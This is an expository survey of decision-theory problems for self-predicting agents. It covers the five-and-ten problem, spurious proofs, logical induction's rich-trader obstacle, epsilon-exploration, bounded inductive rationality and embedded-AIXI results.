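Most agents cannot prove what their actions will lead to, so they have to estimate it. Fallenstein's 2010 example showed that an agent can go wrong by using the probability of an implication. The usual alternative is a conditional probability, which gives quite different results when the antecedent is unlikely. Suppose an agent assigns a 1% probability to taking the $10 and knows that taking it yields 10. The implication "if I take the $10, I get nothing" has a probability of 99%, because it is true whenever the agent takes the $5. But given that the agent takes the $10, the conditional probability of getting nothing is 0/0.01 = 0, and the conditional probability of getting 10 is 0.01/0.01 = 1.

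The second ratio stays at 1 even if the chance of taking the $10 falls to one in a million. If that chance falls to zero, the ratio becomes 0/0 and the agent has no estimate for the $10, but it still needs a number to compare with 5. If the programmer sets the missing estimate to 0, an agent that is certain of taking the $5 will take it, and its certainty will turn out to be correct.

Standard Bayesian theory makes this certainty hard to avoid. It assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the agent gives probability 1 to every logical truth. The output of a deterministic program is such a truth, so a Bayesian agent that knows its own source code also knows its choice before making it. Demski and Garrabrant add that agents without logical omniscience may have the same problem, since they can still work out what they will do.

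### A little uncertainty

People often reply that no real agent is certain of its own action. Even if it knows its code perfectly, it cannot know that its hardware will run the code correctly. The chance of taking the $10 is therefore never exactly zero, so the conditional probability is always defined.

Demski and Garrabrant answer that an agent that is 95% sure it faces a five-and-ten problem can have the usual trouble within that 95%. Let E be the statement that the hardware works and the bills pay what they should. Suppose the agent takes the $5 if it proves "if E, then taking the $5 yields 5 and taking the $10 yields 0". If this sentence has a proof that the agent can find, then either E is false and the sentence is vacuously true, or E is true, the agent takes the $5, and the sentence is true for the familiar reason. By Löb's theorem, the sentence has a proof. The agent now values the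 $10 at 0 in the normal case. Even if it expects the full 10 in all other cases, its estimate for the $10 is

0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.5

The $5 is worth at least 0.95 × 5, or 4.75, so the agent takes it.

An agent that conditions strictly knows that it takes the $5 whenever E is true, so taking the $10 would show that E is false. It would instead estimate the value of the $10 entirely from the abnormal 5% of cases, which may be a poor guide to the normal one. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an example they credit to Rob Bensinger. An agent almost always takes the left path. A cosmic ray could damage its circuits and make it go right, but the damage would also make it insane, which would have many other bad consequences. The agent therefore expects going right to turn out badly, so it goes left.

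Uncertainty about its own actions gives the agent an estimate for each one, but the estimate can still be unreasonable. Suppose the agent takes the $10 bill only after a cosmic ray has done $20 worth of damage to it. Its conditional estimate for taking the $10 is then 10 − 20, or −10. This accurately predicts what happens when the agent takes the $10, but an undamaged agent could have taken the same bill and kept all of it.

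A reader, Gurkenglas, proposed a more careful version in the discussion of *Decision Theory* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), a forum post that covers the same ground as this part of their survey. Gurkenglas's agent chooses a probability p of taking the $10, which can never be exactly 0 or 1. The lowest value allowed is ε, an infinitesimal, which is positive but smaller than any ordinary positive number. The agent's expected utility is a linear function of p, and the agent tries to prove which one. The correct function is 5 + 5p. If the agent instead proved the spurious function 5 − 5p, on which the $10 is worth nothing, it would choose p = ε and expect 5 − 5ε, but it would get 5 + 5ε. Acting on the spurious claim would therefore make it false, so Löb's theorem does not apply.

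Garrabrant replied that this agent is exploring, not just uncertain, because it actually takes the $10 with some small probability. Believing in that chance without acting on it would be unjustified. He also moved the problem outside the agent by considering two agents with the same code. Each chooses a bill, and both get nothing if their choices differ. Since they act alike, each can prove that its utility is 5 + 5p. If each could also prove that its twin takes the $5, it could prove that taking the $10 yields nothing, and so that its utility is 5 − 5p. Suppose an agent that proves two conflicting functions takes the $5 by default. Then a proof that the twin takes the $5 would lead both agents to take it, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

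Gurkenglas answered that the twins cannot prove they act alike, because each has its own random element. They match only with probability 1 − 2ε + 2ε², and if both aim for the $10, each expects almost exactly 10. This seems to make the proposal work in that case, but it relies on randomness that belongs to the agent alone. Garrabrant's broader objection was that such private randomness brings back the boundary between agent and world. If nothing else depends on the agent's coin, conditioning on it amounts to intervening on the action, as causal decision theory does.

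### A market in mathematical statements

An agent that can't deduce everything also needs a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has neither proved nor refuted. The best-known method is logical induction. *Logical Induction* (2016) introduced it as a first step towards models of rational agents that reason about themselves with limited powers of deduction.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains logical induction as a stock market. Each sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on a given day is the reasoner's probability for the sentence, so 50 cents means 50%. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes a slow deductive process that reveals more and more theorems. When this process proves or refutes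 a sentence, traders learn what their shares are worth.

A market is a *logical inductor* if, roughly, no trading strategy that runs in a reasonable time and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits from it. Suppose a market prices "this digit of π is even" at 80 cents for one distant digit after another, although only about half of them are even. A trader that sells one share each day takes in 80 cents and has to pay out $1 about half the time, so it gains about 30 cents a day on average. If it manages its stakes carefully, it can keep doing this forever, so the market is not a logical inductor. A logical inductor can still make mistakes, but not ones that a trader like this could exploit indefinitely.

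Garrabrant and colleagues derive many good properties from this one condition. For example, a logical inductor learns to predict facts long before its deductive process proves them, and it has sensible beliefs about its own later beliefs. An agent might therefore use the market to estimate the expected utility of taking each bill, and take the bill with the higher estimate.

### The trader whose bets never settle

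Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, showed that this agent can take the $5 every time. It faces the same choice each day and, in outline, works like this:

```
def A(n):
    x = the market's estimate of U(n), given A(n) == 5
    y = the market's estimate of U(n), given A(n) == 10
    return 5 if x > y, otherwise 10

def U(n):
    return A(n)
```

The estimates depend on conditional bets, which traders can assemble from ordinary shares. To bet at a price of 30 cents that the utility will be 10 if the agent takes the $10, a trader buys one share of "A = 10 and U = 10" and sells 0.3 shares of "A = 10". At a conditional price of 30 cents, the sale exactly pays for the purchase. If the agent takes the $10 and the utility is 10, the trader gains 70 cents. If the agent takes the $10 and the utility is anything else, the trader loses 30 cents. If the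 agent takes the $5, all these shares are worthless, so the trader neither gains nor loses.

Now suppose that one trader starts with most of the money in the market. Each day it bets that the utility will be 5 if the agent takes the $5 and 0 if the agent takes the $10. No other trader is rich enough to move the prices much, so the market's estimates are close to 5 and 0. The agent takes the $5 and gets 5. The bets about the $5 were accurate, and the bets about the $10 are void. The rich trader has lost nothing and can do the same the next day. (Garrabrant assumes that the deductive process works out each day's result before the next day's trading. If it is slower, the trader can bet only on days that are far enough apart.)

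The trader would have lost money on its estimate of 0 if the agent had taken the $10 even once, but that estimate keeps the agent from taking it. Garrabrant regards spurious proofs as another case of the same phenomenon.

The definition of a logical inductor limits how much traders can win from the market, but not how much an agent can miss out on by choosing badly. One commenter in a forum discussion overlooked this difference when claiming that logical induction had already solved the five-and-ten problem. The commenter argued that a logical inductor's losses are bounded, so a hostile trader might manage the trick once but could not repeat it forever. But Garrabrant's trader wins nothing from the market. After 1,000 days, the agent has $5,000 less than it could have had, and the definition does not limit this shortfall because no trader has taken the money.

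The argument shows only that some logical inductors fail, and it depends on an unusual distribution of wealth among traders. These are better reasons to doubt how widely it applies. A commenter on Garrabrant's post asked whether such a rich trader was representative. The reply was that nobody can analyse these markets very precisely, so researchers often have to consider the worst case.

Another commenter pointed out that the plain five-and-ten problem can be fixed by making the market obey propositional logic and give probability 1 to whatever the deductive process has already proved. "If A = 10, then U = 10" has a short proof, so "A = 10 and U = 0" would get probability 0. The rich trader could then no longer hold the estimate for the $10 at 0, as long as the market gave A = 10 a nonzero probability. But the commenter considered the example only an illustration. Logical induction is meant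 for problems where the agent cannot prove what its actions yield and has to generalise from experience, and it gets no experience of actions it doesn't take.

The person who had asked about the rich trader also suggested adding wealthy traders who would always bet that each action has at least a small chance of happening. This would keep the market's probability for every action above zero, but the rich trader would still lose nothing, because its conditional bets lose money only if the agent sometimes takes the $10, whatever probability the market assigns to that.

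### Exploration and what it teaches

An agent can make sure that it sometimes tries each action by taking every action with some small probability ε, whatever its estimates are. Demski and Garrabrant call this *epsilon-exploration*. With ε at 1%, the agent takes the $10 about once in a hundred days even if the market values it at 0. The bets about the $10 then settle, and the rich trader loses money each time until it can no longer control the price. Garrabrant's agent learns to take the $10 every day except for the small proportion of days when it explores the $5.

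Exploration works only if the agent cannot foresee it. Suppose the agent explored every hundredth day and the market knew the schedule. The rich trader could stop betting on those days and continue to hold the estimate at 0 on the other 99. More generally, an agent that knows when it is not exploring can treat its explorations as a separate case, and then has no reason to apply what it learned from them the rest of the time. Garrabrant's agent therefore explores using pseudorandom numbers that the market cannot predict. Demski and Garrabrant suggest getting the same effect with a probabilistic counterpart of the chicken rule, in which the agent takes a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do.

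An agent that explores must sometimes do things it has good reason to avoid. With the two bills, exploring costs at most $5. But if one of the available actions would destroy the agent, and the agent tries it with a probability of 1% at each decision, its chance of surviving 500 decisions is less than 1%. In his exchange with Gurkenglas, Garrabrant considered an agent that almost never explores but simulates other worlds in which its random numbers made it explore, and learns from those. This avoids most of the danger, but it assumes that the environment does not also learn from the simulated worlds. Otherwise, the environment could reward or punish the agent in one world for what it did in another.

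Even harmless exploration can mislead an agent. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard in a world where all agents, including this one, sometimes explore. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code, and wants someone who would not steal even if they could get away with it. A theft by random exploration might go well for the agent, because the interviewer may be unable to predict it or may see no point in punishing a single anomaly. But an agent that steals as a matter of policy would not get the job. An agent that judges stealing by what happened when it explored therefore overrates stealing as a policy.

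Garrabrant gives a version with the two bills. The agent gets the value of the bill it takes, plus a much larger reward for being predicted to take the $5. The prediction is the market's own probability. Suppose that this extra reward is 100 times the probability, and that the agent explores the less favoured bill 1% of the time:

| Usual choice | Probability of the $5 | Utility of taking the $5 | Utility of taking the $10 |
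|---|---|---|---|
| the $5 | 99% | 104 | 109 |
| the $10 | 1% | 6 | 11 |

The market can't predict when the agent will explore, so its prediction is the same whichever bill the agent takes that day. In both rows, taking the $10 brings 5 more than taking the $5. An agent that usually takes the $5 at first will notice that it earns more on the days it takes the $10, and will switch. It then earns about 11 a day instead of about 104.

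This is essentially Newcomb's problem with a predictor that knows exactly as much as the agent. For the same reason, an agent that explores learns to defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an equally powerful opponent that tries to imitate it. The agent's random defections are unrelated to the opponent's predictions, so they do better than cooperating. The agent then defects more often, and the opponent learns to expect this and defects more often too.

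The estimates in these examples are accurate for the days when the agent explores. They mislead the agent because an action taken unpredictably can have different results from the same action taken for a reason others can foresee. Troll Bridge depends on the same difference, since the troll punishes only one of the agent's two possible reasons for crossing.

### Hypotheses that have to keep their promises

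Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, try to do without values for untaken actions. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. In each round it chooses an option, announces an estimate of the reward it will receive, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory defines a reward only for the option the agent takes, so there is no fact about what reward the other options would have given.

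In each round, every hypothesis in a collection recommends an option to the agent and promises a reward for taking it. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* has to meet two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis infinitely often promises more than the agent's estimate, the agent must have a good reason to reject it. The agent can get such a reason only by repeatedly following the hypothesis's advice and finding that the total reward falls further and further short of the total promised.

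On this scale, let the $5 be worth 0.5 and the $10 be worth 1. Suppose that an agent always takes the $5 and estimates 0.5. One hypothesis recommends the $10 in every round and promises 1, more than the agent's estimate, so the agent has to test it. In every test, the agent earns exactly the promised 1. It therefore has no grounds for rejecting the hypothesis and may do so only finitely many times. From some round on, the agent's estimate must be 1. Since it may not overestimate on average, it must also earn an average of 1, which means taking the $10 in almost every round.

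A hypothesis that promises 0 for the $10 can't prevent this, because the agent considers only hypotheses that promise more than it already expects. Best-first search protects a proof-based agent in a similar way.

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, but cannot bid more than its current wealth. The highest bidder decides what the agent does, pays its bid, and receives the reward. A hypothesis that promises and bids 0.9 for the $5 loses 0.4 each time it wins, so it soon runs out of money. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance in each round. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time, so even one with a bad record eventually gets another test, but the total paid out per round shrinks towards zero. A rich pessimist could set the price of the $10 in Garrabrant's market, but its wealth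 doesn't help it in this auction because it bids 0 and an optimist outbids it.

The two conditions guarantee that if the agent can efficiently identify an option that gives a reward of at least L whenever the agent takes it, the agent's long-run average reward is at least L. This guarantee covers problems in which an option's value is not well defined. For example, suppose the first option gives a reward of 1/2, while the second gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent that always took the more valuable option would contradict itself, because choosing either option would make the other more valuable. The inductive agent learns to take the first option, which reliably gives 1/2 when the agent takes it.

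The guarantee can be far below the best possible reward, as in Garrabrant's Newcomb-like problem. Taking the $5 brings a large reward only if the market expects the agent to take it. Otherwise, it might bring little more than 5. Taking the $10 always brings at least 10, so the guarantee is only 10 (before scaling the rewards to lie between 0 and 1), although about 104 is possible.

Oesterheld and colleagues considered basing their theory on a logical inductor, but Garrabrant's argument was an obstacle. Random exploration would overcome it, but they found it unsatisfactory to require a rational agent to explore randomly. They also object to the common standard of minimising *regret*, which is how much more the agent would have received from a better option. Suppose an agent takes option 1 with probability p. Option 1 pays 1/4 + p/2, and option 2 always pays p/4 more. An agent that always takes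 option 1 gets 3/4, but has a regret of 1/4 because option 2 would have paid 1. An agent that always takes option 2 gets only 1/4, but has no regret because both options then pay the same. The agent therefore minimises regret by always taking option 2, which reduces the value of the option it rejects but also its own payoff.

The theory's guarantees hold only in the long run. An agent that meets both conditions may take the $5 for any finite number of rounds, and the theory does not cover a single choice between the bills. The theory also assumes that there is always another round, but the repeated tests it requires bring back the danger of exploration, since a hypothesis can predict a high reward for an action that would destroy the agent.

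### Agents that predict their own actions

Recent work has returned to agents that predict their own actions. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe an agent that considers many possible "universes". Each universe assigns probabilities to what the agent will do and what it will then observe. After each action and observation, the agent shifts weight to the universes that made it likely. It evaluates an action by what it would expect to observe after conditioning on that action.

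This estimate is undefined for any action to which the agent gives probability 0. Meulemans and colleagues therefore assume a *grain of uncertainty*, meaning that the agent gives every possible history a positive probability. They note that this is easy to arrange by including one universe in which all actions and observations are uniformly random.

The assumption ensures that the estimate exists, but the estimate can still be wrong. Suppose the agent considers the random universe and several others in which it is certain to take the $5 and get 5. Conditioning on taking the $10 rules out every universe except the random one. If the possible payoffs there are 0, 1, 5 and 10, the agent expects 4 on average from taking the $10. It therefore takes the $5 and gets 5, which strengthens its belief in the universes where it always does so. A richer collection would include universes where the agent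 sometimes takes the $10 and gets 10, but the grain of uncertainty alone does not give them enough weight.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agent's predictions become accurate if the true universe is in its collection. The agent in the example meets this condition because it does always take the $5. But the theorem concerns the history that actually occurs, in which the agent never takes the $10. So the main result about several such agents is that they approach a *subjective* equilibrium, in which each agent does nearly the best it can according to its own beliefs.

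Predictions can go wrong even for actions the agent takes. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a variant of AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which considers every computable environment and favours simpler ones. AIXI treats its actions as coming from outside the environment, whereas the variant predicts actions and observations as a single sequence. Wyeth and Hutter prove that even when the environment just returns the agent's last action as the next observation, the variant never becomes reliably confident of this rule for some sequences of actions.

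An adversary has to choose those actions, and no computer program could generate them. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the agent's own choices would ever produce such a sequence. The variant's probabilities can also add up to less than 1. Rescaling them to add up to 1 repairs the failure for every deterministic environment. Whether a similar repair works for environments that involve chance is an open problem.

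Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, gets a more general result for a different idealised predictor. The predictor uses an oracle that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle, and answers randomly where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. It can learn rules that cover only part of a sequence, such as "every second bit repeats the one before it", even if no program could generate the remaining bits. It can also learn rules that only set limits on the probabilities. If the remaining bits are an agent's actions, the predictor can learn what follows from them without having to predict the agent. But if the agent always takes the $5, the sequence the predictor learns from contains no example of what follows taking the $10.
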